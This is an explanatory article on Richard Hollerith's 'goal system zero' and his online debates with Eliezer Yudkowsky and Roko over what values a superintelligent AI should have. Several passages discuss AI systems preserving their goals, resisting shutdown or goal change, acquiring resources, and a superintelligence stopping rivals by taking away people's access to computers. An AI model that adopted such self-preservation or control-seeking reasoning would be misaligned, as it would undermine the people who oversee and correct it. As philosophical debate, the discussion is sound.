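# Richard Hollerith's "goal system zero" and his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over the values of a Friendly AI

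## Who Richard Hollerith is and what the Friendly AI debate was about

Richard Hollerith is an online commenter on artificial intelligence and ethics. Since 2007 he has written on the group blog Overcoming Bias and its offshoot LessWrong, mostly by commenting on other people's posts. His main proposal, "goal system zero", is about the goals a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should have. It holds that only chains of effects that continue indefinitely have value in themselves. Hollerith therefore disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), who planned a superintelligence that would act on humanity's own values. Most of their argument dates from late 2007 to early 2009.

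### The commenter and the record

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. The comments on those posts were moved too, and Hollerith's writing now appears under several account names. He is Richard_Hollerith and Richard_Hollerith2 in comments from the Overcoming Bias years, then rhollerith, rhollerith_dot_com and, most recently, RHollerith. He also wrote about topics other than AI, arguing as rhollerith_dot_com, for instance, that an online-only community could hardly match the friendships of LessWrong's New York group.

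Hollerith was reading Yudkowsky by 2001, well before the blog existed. In *All of Richard_Hollerith2's Comments + Replies*, he recalled learning advice on persuasion that year from Yudkowsky's "Singularity Writing Advice", and added that it worked even for his own "outre moral beliefs". In a discussion of comment moderation, he called himself "one of the most persistent critics of Eliezer's plans and moral positions". He was disputing a claim that Yudkowsky did most of the moderating, and said that none of his comments on Yudkowsky's posts had been unpublished, while three on Hanson's posts had. He added that Hanson had done nothing wrong, since unpublishing was necessary to keep comment quality high. But he once called it "refreshing" to find a Yudkowsky post on morality that he completely agreed with, and he said that his unusual framework led him to the same conclusions as other people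 about using unethical means for supposedly ethical ends.

Other readers were divided about Hollerith. In August 2008 Yudkowsky published *Invisible Frameworks*, a post arguing against a related proposal by a commenter called Roko. Marcello, one of the first to reply, asked whether such arguments were worth Yudkowsky's time. Another reader wondered if the aim was to bring back Roko, Hollerith "and others lost in the wild" to something more productive. A third objected to pairing Hollerith with Roko and found Hollerith's idea "very interesting".

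Hollerith set out the proposal more fully on his blog. Tim Tyler's *Handicapped Superintelligence* gives the blog's title as "Danger Level Four" and its subtitle as "If we build a superhuman AI, what goal do we give it?", and lists "Goal System Zero" as a separate page. In *All of rhollerith's Comments + Replies*, rhollerith says the blog's main theme was how much people care about avoiding bad inner experiences compared with bad effects on external reality. He did not present the ethics as his own invention. He told Hanson that someone else had written four books about it, and he recommended a writer, Garcia, who had spent thirty years talking with people who seemed sincere about the same system. On its justification, he wrote that "a system of valuing things is a definition", and that this one had his loyalty.

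The record has gaps. The blog may survive only in web archives. Hollerith gave Hanson links to his most complete description, but the comment has lost their addresses. LessWrong's lists of his comments show only the opening of the longer ones. Some copies of the old threads lack commenters' names, so readers have to work out who wrote a comment from the account pages or the replies. One unsigned comment under a November 2007 Yudkowsky post sets out the central idea of goal system zero, and a later commenter answers it with "Richard- I read your post." The view matches what the rhollerith account defended in 2009, so the attribution is safe, but it is still an inference. The same is true of an unsigned comment in the *Invisible Frameworks* thread whose writer mentions two entries "at my blog" on goal system zero.

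### Terminal and instrumental values

Yudkowsky (2007) supplied the vocabulary for the dispute in a November post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He imagines a man whose sister has flesh-eating pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life, and English uses "want" for both. But he would fight to keep the penicillin from her if he expected it to kill her. Penicillin has instrumental value for him because he wants it only as a means to something else. Her survival is a terminal value, something he wants for its own sake.

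Yudkowsky then puts numbers on the example. The man assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome in which his sister lives and 0 to the outcome in which she dies. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(penicillin) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

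EU(no penicillin) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

The man picks the action with the higher sum, so he treats her. Penicillin has no utility of its own and matters only because it changes the probabilities. If he came to believe that she was allergic and that treatment would cut her chance of survival to 0.1, he would refuse the drug, because her chance without it is 0.3. His terminal value would be the same in both cases. People who disagree about a policy may therefore share all their terminal values and differ only on the facts, though Yudkowsky thought they seldom notice this in angry arguments.

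Yudkowsky assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and he treats confusing the two as a programmer would treat a type error. He uses the distinction to answer the philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish because everyone cares only about their own states of mind. If a mother dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, this philosopher says she must have valued that choice most. But that shows only that the action had the highest expected utility in her eyes, which is true of any choice an expected utility maximizer makes. The outcome she wanted could still have been her son's survival rather than a feeling of her own. Hollerith's position depends on this possibility as much as Yudkowsky's does, because his terminal values concern effects on the world and not anyone's experience of them.

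This simple model has no instrumental values, because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once the planner represents chains of causes. If some state B regularly leads to C, a planner who wants C can save effort by looking for ways to reach B. Yudkowsky regards this as only a computational shortcut, which an agent should drop wherever B stops leading to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to the shop for chocolate needs to get into the car, but does not tear off the door with a steam shovel to do it.

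The model also doesn't specify how far into the future an outcome extends. Yudkowsky considers the case where saving the sister somehow causes a black hole to swallow the Earth, and he handles it by counting her recovery and the black hole together as one outcome. A commenter objected that a terminal value still seemed to commit its holder to a view about all futures, and so to an endless calculation. Hollerith, in an unsigned reply, agreed that this was "a real problem" and said he solved it by pushing his terminal values indefinitely far into the future.

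A person's terminal values are hard to identify, and Yudkowsky compares finding them to archaeology. When Anna Salamon, another LessWrong participant, questioned Hollerith about his values in 2009, she said that "preference" can mean a felt pull, or a pattern that an outsider could use to predict what someone does. It can also mean whatever is right according to a person's intellectual framework, or a framework that the verbal part of a person tries to impose on the rest. She took Hollerith to be talking about frameworks. He answered that his stated preferences were extremely useful for predicting his behaviour, because the part of him loyal to the framework was very good at getting the rest of him to serve it. This is a strong claim, and other people can hardly check it from his comments.

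### Friendly AI and the choice of values

The Friendly AI debate assumed that designers could choose a machine's terminal values and build them in. Such a machine needs a goal system, meaning its goals together with a rule for resolving conflicts between them. In *All of RHollerith's Comments + Replies*, Hollerith prefers this term to "goals" because a list of goals alone does not determine what an agent will do when two of them conflict.

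"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity and remain good as it improves itself. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, broke the task of building one into parts. The designers must keep the AI's target fixed while it rewrites its own code, choose something nice for it to do, and define the target in a way that does not lead the AI to wipe out the human species by default. He thought the last part was the hard one. For example, an AI whose target is a reward button, pressed when users are pleased, might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers that represent reward, and an AI trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

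Hollerith disagreed with Yudkowsky over the choice of something nice for the AI to do. Yudkowsky rated this part of the problem as middling in difficulty and warned that people argue about it too much because it is the easiest part to argue about. But he thought a project that had solved every other part could fail just as completely at this one.

The choice of values mattered so much because nobody expected a chance to correct it later. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted that once an AI is smart enough for guaranteed self-improvement, its values freeze forever. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a proposed change to its goals by how many paperclips it expects to result, so it will reject a change that would make it care about people instead. Hollerith made the same point years later, when a LessWrong user suggested that an AI might improve its own goals.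 He asked by what standard, if not its existing goal system, the AI would count the new goals as an improvement. The user replied that one could write a goal system with an instruction to change when the AI learns something good. But the original goal system would then have to define "good", so the designers would still have to choose the right values at the start.

Muehlhauser and Helm, in a paper for Yudkowsky's institute, start from the argument that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for humans to stop, which is why some researchers want to give it human goals before then. They then argue, from moral philosophy and the psychology of motivation, that human values are complex and very difficult to specify. Hollerith accepted the idea of a single dominant system. He expected that a superintelligence endorsed by either him or Yudkowsky would deliberately prevent any rival from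 arising, and noted that it could do this without killing anyone, by taking away people's access to unsupervised computers.

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, whatever their terminal values, will tend to improve themselves, reason and act rationally, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A chess program and a program that maximises a share price have different goals, but each will achieve less if someone switches it off or takes away its computers. The drives are therefore instrumental values shared by very many goal systems. Commenters under *Invisible Frameworks* disagreed about how widely this applies. One held that a truly conscious AI might see through its goals, as experienced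 meditators say they do, and that Omohundro relied too heavily on the rational agent of economics. A defender replied that agents who fall short of that model waste their resources. He conceded that designers could block some drives, for example with a clause that shuts the AI down in 2100, but thought it much harder to write goals that let humans switch an AI off without motivating it to switch itself off. Hollerith, too, treated self-preservation as a means, saying that one could build an AI that tries to go on existing only because otherwise it could not help the humans.

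### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He did not want the programmers to write their favourite values into the machine, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. Under CEV, no one would have to list human values beforehand.

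Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Correcting one fact is enough to identify Fred's volition in this case. In harder cases, the AI would need a detailed model of Fred's mind to predict what he would want if he learned a great deal, thought for longer, and became more like the person he wishes he were. For example, Fred might intend to kill Steve out of hatred but say he is doing it to protect others. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would deepen over the years, then the murder is not part of his volition.

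CEV applies this to everyone together, including how people would influence one another as they matured. Yudkowsky gave provisional names to three possible problems. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as rejecting a banana if offered one and complaining if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and where there is no strong disagreement. A firm and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote.

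The scheme also favours caution. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

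CEV depends on how much human wishes would agree, and Hollerith became a test case. Salamon and Rayhawk quote a remark that is almost certainly Yudkowsky's, since they address their reply to him: "Hollerith, you are now officially as weird as a Yudkowskian alien." They ask Yudkowsky how he explains this and raise three possibilities. Hollerith might give up his stated values if he knew more and thought faster. There might be a reasonable way of extrapolating under which all normal people end up near Hollerith's goal. Or two fairly normal people, each extrapolated in some reasonable way, might end up as far apart as Hollerith and Yudkowsky seemed to be. If disagreements of the third kind were common and strongly held, CEV would have little to act on, because under its rules strong opposition reduces coherence.

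## What goal system zero values, and how it handles hard cases

Hollerith's values were so unusual that they made him a test case for CEV, but he offered them as the answer to an ordinary puzzle about consequences. A commenter named Douglas had raised the puzzle under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, asking where people should stop calculating, since whatever they name as their end has further consequences.

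J Thomas, another commenter, agreed that in principle a terminal value should cover the whole future of the universe, but thought that in practice people check only for the side effects they have learned to look for. When Douglas repeated that the trouble began with looking further ahead, J Thomas answered with the old joke in which a patient says it hurts when he does this and the doctor tells him not to do it. Someone else compared the problem to a chess program that looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards. Unless the game ends there, those positions are special only because the program stopped calculating at them. The commenter suggested that, since the game never ends for people, a "terminal value" might also be just a place where someone stopped. Someone pointed out in reply that in Yudkowsky's sense only wins, losses and draws are terminal for the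 chess player. A terminal value describes what an agent prefers, whatever the limits of its calculations.

Hollerith wrote that in his system "only causal chains of indefinite length have nonzero intrinsic importance or value". A causal chain is a series of events, each bringing about the next. A chain that ends, however far in the future, has no value in itself. Each link is a finite event, so no single link has value of its own, and the value must belong to the chain as a whole.

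This answer does not follow from the puzzle, because refusing to stop at an arbitrary date is a reason to count late consequences but not to give early ones a value of zero. Yudkowsky's model already avoids the arbitrary stop by treating an entire history as one outcome, and a happy century in the middle can add to that history's value. Hollerith therefore needed a further preference for what is permanent. He sometimes described his moral reasoning as guided by algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could state a set of values, and compared this to Occam's razor. A rule that mentions only endless chains is short, but its brevity will persuade only people who want their values to be simple in this sense.

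An invented example shows how hard the rule is on finite goods. Project A is certain to give a population a billion years of happiness and leaves no trace afterwards. Project B has a 1% chance of producing a gain in knowledge that goes on having effects forever, and otherwise achieves nothing. If V is the value of that endless chain, and V is greater than zero, then:

EU(A) = 1 × 0 = 0

EU(B) = (0.01 × V) + (0.99 × 0) = 0.01V

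B wins however large V is, even if A lasts a trillion years. The method is probably Hollerith's, though the projects and numbers are not. rhollerith once said he would welcome readers checking whether his writings used probability distributions and utility functions correctly, which suggests he reasoned this way.

### Two activities, and whether they are ends

The fullest surviving statement of what the system would have an AI do is a short passage copied from Hollerith's site by the reader who found his idea "very interesting", in the discussion where Marcello questioned the use of arguing about Roko. First, the AI should increase "the security and the robustness of the goal-implementing process", meaning whatever system is pursuing the goal. Hollerith expected this to require vast computations and machines that leave Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Such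 machines would presumably protect the process from any disaster confined to one place. Second, the AI should refine the model of reality available to the process. Hollerith called this "physical research" and named physics and cosmology as the most essential disciplines for it.

The passage does not label either activity an end or a means. The spacecraft and the computation are plainly means, since Hollerith introduces them as things that greater security "will probably entail". If the two activities are the ends, the process protects itself so that it can go on protecting itself, and the word "goal" in "goal-implementing process" refers to nothing else. The 2007 definition gives a better reading, in which endless causal chains are the end, a secure process can keep them going, and an accurate model shows it which actions will start them. This reading fits a remark by Richard_Hollerith2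 that he had "very few ultimate ends", but it is still a reconstruction.

Another participant in the thread with Marcello listed goal system zero as a synonym for Omohundro's basic AI drives and for Roko's universal instrumental values. Goal system zero does overlap with these, because security and knowledge help with nearly any long-term goal. But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips gathers resources so that it can eventually make them, while an AI with goal system zero would have no later goal to use its resources for.

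Hollerith's comments use the name without explaining the "zero". The reader who copied the passage wrote of a "zero-goal", and expected a conscious, self-improving AI to adopt something like it after seeing that its other goals were arbitrary. But Hollerith thought any well-engineered general intelligence was extremely unlikely to change its terminal goals, so in his view someone would have to build goal system zero into it deliberately.

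The Garcia Hollerith recommended is probably John David Garcia and presumably the author of the four books, although the comment gives only a surname. Hollerith warned readers about Garcia's "eccentric scientific opinions" but valued his dozens of small tricks and insights into how people go wrong when thinking about ethics of this kind.

### Which effects last, and how to compare them

A commenter called dclayh told Hollerith that caring only about permanent effects was "highly bizarre", especially since everything that happens is permanent in the sense that it occupies a region of four-dimensional spacetime. Hollerith replied that general relativity treats time quite differently from the other dimensions, so one can pick it out and ask what comes later. That is a fair answer to the point about spacetime, but it doesn't address the everyday problem that almost any act seems to have some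 effect that never ends. A wave of the hand disturbs the air, the disturbance spreads, and the world may never again be exactly as it would have been.

Expected value helps here because nobody can predict whether the disturbed air will do good or harm in a million years, so the possible effects roughly cancel and the wave of the hand scores about zero. An act scores well or badly only if someone can tell whether its endless effects are likely to do good or harm. This would give an AI a strong reason to do physical research first. Hollerith didn't spell this argument out, but he took small, indirect risks seriously. Richard Kennaway had asked readers to choose between a bodily injury and 24 hours of unimaginable pain with no lasting after-effects. Hollerith chose the pain "without hesitation", and would have chosen it even if the alternative were a speck of dust in his eye, because the speck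 had a nonzero chance of damaging his sight.

Comparing two endless chains requires a measure as well as a direction. Suppose one chain produces one unit of value per century forever and another produces two. The second looks better, but both totals are infinite. Multiplying by the probability of success doesn't help, since 1% of infinity is as large as 50% of it.

A later commenter under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gave an example of an endless sum that stays finite. An agent cares only about eating, and each future meal is half as likely as the one before:

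1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 2

But the first meal contributes half of this total, and all the meals after the tenth add only about 0.002. Shrinking weights make the sum manageable by putting nearly all the value close to the present, and Hollerith wanted the reverse.

A long-run average would suit Hollerith better. The two chains above average one and two units per century, so the second is better, and a 50% chance of it is worth as much as the first for certain. Nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time can change the average, as his rule requires. But an AI could then put off its work for a billion years without losing any value, provided the wait did not make failure more likely. Some chains also rise and fall in longer and longer swings, so their average never settles, and the AI would need another rule to rank them.

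### Small chances and a universe that ends

Taken literally, the rule lets any chance of an endless good, however small, outweigh every finite good. If the 1% in the example were one in a trillion, B would still rank higher, because A scores zero. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Such a stark case would seldom arise in practice, since a population that flourished for a billion years would almost certainly have some chance of doing something permanent. A real choice would usually be between two small chances of endless effects, and nobody could estimate either.

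MBlume raised a more basic worry: as far as anyone knows, the universe will eventually run down, and if nothing temporary matters, everything in such a universe has a utility of zero. Hollerith agreed it was more likely than not that our spacetime can support life and intelligence for only a finite time. But he thought another "compartment of reality" might support them indefinitely, and that for our actions to matter, it would be enough to influence someone who influences someone who communicates with it.

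His answer holds up better than it may seem to. Let q be the probability that endless effects are possible at all. If they are impossible, every action scores zero, so for any action:

EU(action) = q × EU(action, if endless effects are possible) + (1 − q) × 0

As long as the agent's actions don't change q, q multiplies the value of every option by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. An agent that puts q at 1% should therefore make the same choices as one that puts it at 99%. The agent would act as if the universe had a way out, even if it thought there probably wasn't one.

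Goal system zero breaks down only if q is exactly zero. Hollerith at first said that if he and his friends could have no permanent effect, "then I have no preference for what happens". Kennaway replied with another scene, in which Ming the Merciless, the villain of the Flash Gordon stories, has learned from his scientists that everything will pass away and asks Hollerith whether he is truly indifferent to the branding iron. Hollerith admitted that he was "not completely indifferent" and would try to get Ming to let him go. Salamon doubted that an absolutely convincing proof of the end of everything would stop Hollerith from eating breakfast, or make his behaviour as random as the movements of inanimate things. Hollerith then took back the claim that he would have no preferences, saying he had not thought seriously about what his aims would be in that case.

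With this concession, goal system zero looks more like a rule of priority than a complete account of what Hollerith wanted. Permanent effects come first, and ordinary preferences decide when no such effects are at stake. He kept this order strict, saying he would always choose a positive permanent effect over avoiding torture if he could, though he thought that almost everybody gives in under torture.

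### Wireheading, paperclips and black holes

Goal system zero clearly rejects wireheading. When a commenter named Julian brought it up, Hollerith agreed that becoming a wirehead was "no better than just shooting yourself". He was describing someone who would never again affect the outside world except by needing support and maintenance. Under goal system zero, that person's bliss has no value because it is an internal experience, and everything they might have done is lost, just as it would be if they had died. The rule treats pleasure differently when it leaves someone able to work. Hollerith later recalled that even while he was loyal to goal system zero, the best thing he could do was often to stop planning and rest.

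The paperclip case came up in early 2009, after Yudkowsky published a story about the Babyeaters, aliens who eat their own conscious children. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a universe of paperclips to the Babyeaters, as long as the AI making the paperclips ran no sentient simulations. Richard_Hollerith2 observed that a vast region of paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years. To rule this out, he first had the AI stay to guard its paperclips, then replaced it with a superintelligence that piles all the matter it can reach into supermassive black holes. He argued that, with no ordinary matter nearby, the black holes could never turn into anything interesting unless our understanding of physics is fundamentally wrong.

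Would Yudkowsky still prefer that to the Babyeaters? He said he would, of course. Hollerith had expected the answer and was shocked by it anyway, since he considered the black holes the most evil end he had been able to imagine. The Babyeaters' suffering was, by contrast, "merely subjective experience". What horrified him, he explained, was the loss of potential. Suffering passes, as a bad flu does, and the future can then be as bright as before, whereas the black holes would remain until the end of time. (Physicists expect even the largest black holes to evaporate eventually, though the thin radiation left behind would hardly be more promising.)

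As this case shows, the 2007 definition specifies which effects count but not which of them are good. A universe of black holes is about as lasting an effect as anyone could produce, so it would be a great success if permanence were all that mattered. Hollerith filled the gap by asking whether interesting things could still happen, but an AI would need a definition of "interesting" before it could do the same. He could also imagine purposes that would justify dropping matter into a black hole, which he noted is a very potent way of producing free energy.

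### The objection that only experience matters

A reader of Hollerith's fuller account told him, under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, that his conclusions were largely right and his premises totally wrong. The reader thought only subjective experience was valuable. The two could still agree on conclusions because a person who wants good experiences to continue for as long as possible also wants a civilization that survives and understands physics. Hollerith and the reader would support the same projects until they had to choose between an experience and a lasting effect.

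Hollerith replied most directly in the torture discussion, where he wrote, as rhollerith, that there is no "counter or accumulator somewhere" that goes up with every good experience and down with every bad one. This argument is weak because there is no counter for endless causal chains either, and someone can value experience without believing that such a counter exists.

Wireheading gives Hollerith a better argument. If only experience mattered, a lifetime of artificial bliss should be close to ideal, yet most people would refuse it. But their refusal shows only that they care about something besides experience. They could also value friendship, achievement, or knowing the truth, without caring whether these have effects that last forever.

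Hollerith could also decline to argue. Writing as Richard_Hollerith2, he held that beliefs about what should be the case do not require evidence, and asked what would count as evidence for or against one. Robert Miles answered that nothing would if the belief stood alone, but that one can test a person's normative beliefs against each other. Goal system zero does fairly well on that test, because Hollerith accepted nearly all of its unpleasant results. It does worse where the rule alone does not explain his reactions, as with the black holes.

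Under the rule, pain is bad only because of its effects, such as injuring people or changing what they go on to do. Hollerith warned Kennaway, citing the trauma therapist Peter Levine, that surgery is a major cause of post-traumatic stress and that the damage has little to do with episodic memory. The hardest result to accept, for anyone who thinks experience matters at all, is that a universe in which unconscious machines protected themselves and did physics forever would score as well as one full of people doing the same, if the lasting effects were equal.

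rhollerith suggested a cleaner test than Kennaway's. Offer people a choice between dying painlessly and dying after 24 hours of intense pain, and ask what benefit to their best friend or to humanity would lead them to choose the pain. Many would accept it to save the friend's life, which shows that they give weight to something outside their own experience. To agree with Hollerith, they would also have to accept it for any permanent improvement to the world, however slight.

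## The dispute with Yudkowsky over what an AI should value

Yudkowsky argued against values of this general kind in *Invisible Frameworks*, which he published on 22 August 2008, but his target was Roko and not Hollerith. Roko had proposed "universal instrumental values": people should adopt as ends whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as means. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

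1. Whatever they ultimately want, most agents will seek security, knowledge and resources as means.
2. Aims that most agents share are less arbitrary than aims that only humans have.
3. People should prefer less arbitrary aims when choosing their ends.
4. So people should want security, knowledge and resources for their own sake.

The agents in this argument can want the same thing and still conflict. On Roko's blog, a commenter named Carl imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each would want power for agents like itself, and might prefer all agents to have less power if that served its own ends better. Roko replied that he was considering each agent in isolation.

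Roko also didn't want anyone to build these values into an AI, because he thought it far too dangerous to use brand new philosophical ideas that way. He favoured CEV. He was trying to formalize transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Hollerith, however, was asking on his blog what goal to give a superhuman AI, so he had more at stake in the argument than Roko did.

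### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky objected that someone who follows Roko's advice forgets what the means were for. His earlier post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, has a good example. Someone is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's whole supply. He takes the car keys back out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza. To put invented numbers on this, let chocolate have a utility of 1 and let the pizza arrive with probability 0.9:

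EU(drive) = 0 × 1 = 0

EU(order pizza) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Now suppose he notices that nearly every agent finds travel useful, and therefore gives driving a utility of 1 for its own sake:

EU(drive) = (0 × 1) + 1 = 1

He drives to the empty shop. Yudkowsky called this double-counting, because the chance of getting chocolate already accounted for all the value driving should have.

Marcello offered a harsher example than aimless driving. Destroying every agent with different goals would also seem to help with almost any goal, but few people would want to adopt that as an end. Another commenter replied that animals rarely wage war on their own species because the losses are too great. That may keep extermination off the list of generally useful actions for now, but an AI that could do it with little loss would have to add it back. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had been choosing items that appeal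 to humans, such as creativity, and looking for reasons to leave out the others.

Yudkowsky also attacked the preference for what is universal. He had invented the Pebblesorters, creatures who care about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which is always a prime number. To them, "13 and 7!" is a decisive argument against a heap of 91. Whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on who is asking, but humans don't care how big the heaps are. Likewise, "How many agents want this as a means?" has a definite answer once we decide how to count agents, but an AI that makes paperclips has no reason to care about the answer. Roko cared because humans tend to feel that a valid argument should persuade everyone. Yudkowsky didn't object to using that instinct, but he asked why we shouldn't also let health, happiness and knowledge move us.

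Roko at first thought this proved too little. He took Yudkowsky to be calling a moral theory objective only if every possible mind would accept it. No theory could pass that test, since someone could write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Roko rejected the definition and said that some systems of value might still be special because of the way reality is. But Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on the definition. He was willing to call health right even though some minds would never care about it, and he objected that Roko counted such indifference against health but not against universality.

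After long thought, Roko conceded that the criticism was "largely correct". He wrote that finding universality compelling was itself a preference, and that one could reject it like any other. He thought it might still be possible to define a system of values that was special in some objective way, "but quite frankly, who cares? Richard Hollerith apparently still does..."

### Whether the reply reaches Hollerith

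Hollerith evidently thought the post concerned him. He said in the comments that he had written two entries on his blog in reply, one on goal system zero and one on how it would treat rival goal systems. He added that he had been thinking about this part of the space of possible goals for longer than Roko had, but would not be surprised if Roko overtook him, "because I am old and he is young".

The charge of turning means into ends mostly doesn't apply to Hollerith. His 2007 argument started from the fact that consequences go on indefinitely, and it doesn't mention what other agents want. If the goal is endless causal chains, then security and physics are ordinary means to it, and an AI should drop either one wherever it stops helping. But the charge still partly applies, because someone can fairly ask what the endless chain is for. If the only answer is that it should continue, Hollerith's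 spacecraft look rather like Roko's car.

Yudkowsky's point about preferences applies to Hollerith, but Hollerith had already granted most of it. He called his system a definition that had his loyalty, and he didn't think that beliefs about what should be the case required evidence. Pointing out that a paperclip AI would disagree therefore doesn't refute him. But he can't claim that permanence or simplicity makes his values less arbitrary than Yudkowsky's, because favoring short rules is also a preference, one that most minds would lack.

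The reader who expected a conscious AI to end up with something like goal system zero was still relying on a version of the convergence argument. But an AI that discovers its goals are arbitrary has no reason to give them up unless it already objects to arbitrary goals, and that objection would have to come from its designers or its training.

### The exchange with Carl

Hollerith also argued about convergence with someone he identified only as Carl, who had told him, "Avoiding transformation into Goal System Zero is a nearly universal instrumental value". This was probably Carl Shulman, who commented on Yudkowsky's posts and wrote guest posts for the late-2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the future of AI.

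The remark turns Roko's test against goal system zero, which the test was supposed to support. Almost any agent has a reason to resist having its goals replaced, whatever the new goals are. So if something were valuable because most agents wanted it, avoiding goal system zero would be valuable too.

Richard_Hollerith2 asked whether Carl meant this as an argument against goal system zero, and said that it applied equally to CEV "and almost every other goal system". He was right, but Yudkowsky never recommended CEV because most agents would welcome it, so the observation does not weaken his case. It does weaken any case that relies on a goal's popularity, as Roko's did, though Hollerith's 2007 case did not.

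Hollerith added that an agent's goals were more likely to change into goal system zero than into CEV, though he considered any such change extremely unlikely in a well-engineered AI. The comparison is plausible, because CEV requires a great deal of information about human beings, which an AI would be unlikely to gain through accidental damage to its goals. An agent that lost its purpose but kept protecting itself and doing research would look much like one with goal system zero. But the greater likelihood of ending up with a goal by accident doesn't make that goal worth having.

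Carl's premise was, and largely still is, the standard view. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is value amendment a convergent instrumental goal* explained that almost any goal "will be better satisfied if it preserves itself" than if another replaces it. The participant still expected early AI systems to have unstable goals, because keeping goals stable is hard and the systems wouldn't yet be good at it.

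Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against the standard view that rationality about means requires an agent to preserve its goals. They hold that an agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. If an AI gives up the goal of making paperclips at noon, its idleness afterwards frustrates nothing it still wants. But the AI still has the goal when it decides to give it up, and it can foresee that fewer paperclips will result. A LessWrong commenter on the paper thought the disagreement was largely about words, and wrote that the agents to fear want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such an agent would presumably turn down a pill that made it stop caring. If Southan and colleagues are right, capable agents are free to change their goals, but nothing pushes them all towards the same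 one.

### Later readers and the idea of an attractor

Readers continued to group goal system zero with theories of convergence. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, someone questioned the claim that there was no universal morality to which even a paperclip AI would converge. Another commenter offered goal system zero and Roko's values as candidates for such a morality. By this commenter's account, agents serious about their long-term goals will take control of large amounts of space and resources before doing much else, to avoid fates such as being eaten by aliens. The commenter called this behaviour "something like an attractor in ethics-space". A designer could keep an AI away from it by making the AI care less about the distant future or by adding constraints, but the AI would then be less likely to achieve its long-term goal.

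One reader asked whether Roko or Hollerith had taken the idea further and was told that Hollerith had written several pages on it, but that the best-known continuation was Omohundro's work on the basic AI drives. Someone else noticed the weak point in the idea, which is that seizing resources to achieve an end is different from coming to want them as an end. A later LessWrong post grouped goal system zero, Roko's values, Omohundro's drives and CEV as "convergence theories" of ethics. A commenter objected that this confused Omohundro's prediction of how AI systems would behave with Hollerith's and Roko's proposals about what to value. The objection seems right, and it explains why an accurate prediction by Omohundro isn't evidence for Hollerith's proposal.

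More recently, a LessWrong writer has argued that competition would make minds converge. Among agents that have to survive and improve themselves, those that care about intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world will tend to beat those that care about paperclips. The writer concludes that if minds converge on anything, it is the growth of intelligence rather than human morality or paperclips. This is very close to Hollerith's two activities. Critics replied that an AI without rivals could keep whatever goal it started with. The writer answered that Rome and the British Empire had also dominated their worlds and still had to adapt. Hollerith could hardly use this argument, since he expected the first superintelligence to prevent any rival from arising, which would leave no competition to eliminate an AI that wants paperclips.

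### A billion galaxies of fun

Hollerith and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about human values themselves. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thought human values had many parts, and that losing any one of certain parts could ruin the future even if the rest survived.

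Yudkowsky's best example is boredom. Humans dislike doing the same thing again and again, but he argued that most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. An AI with every human value except boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent experience. In the comments, he gave rough estimates of the chance that an evolved alien species would have such traits, rating something like pleasure and pain as high, a human sort of boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For an AI that makes paperclips, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and boredom to low.

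A commenter objected that this confuses values with their implementation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scored positions with a function of some 8,000 parts. If all of them were lost, anyone who knew that the aim was to win at chess could work out a replacement. The commenter suggested that human values might also be just the working parts of something simpler. Someone replied that if Deep Blue had loved each of the 8,000 parts for its own sake, it would have regarded their loss as a disaster and wouldn't have cared what its programmers wanted.

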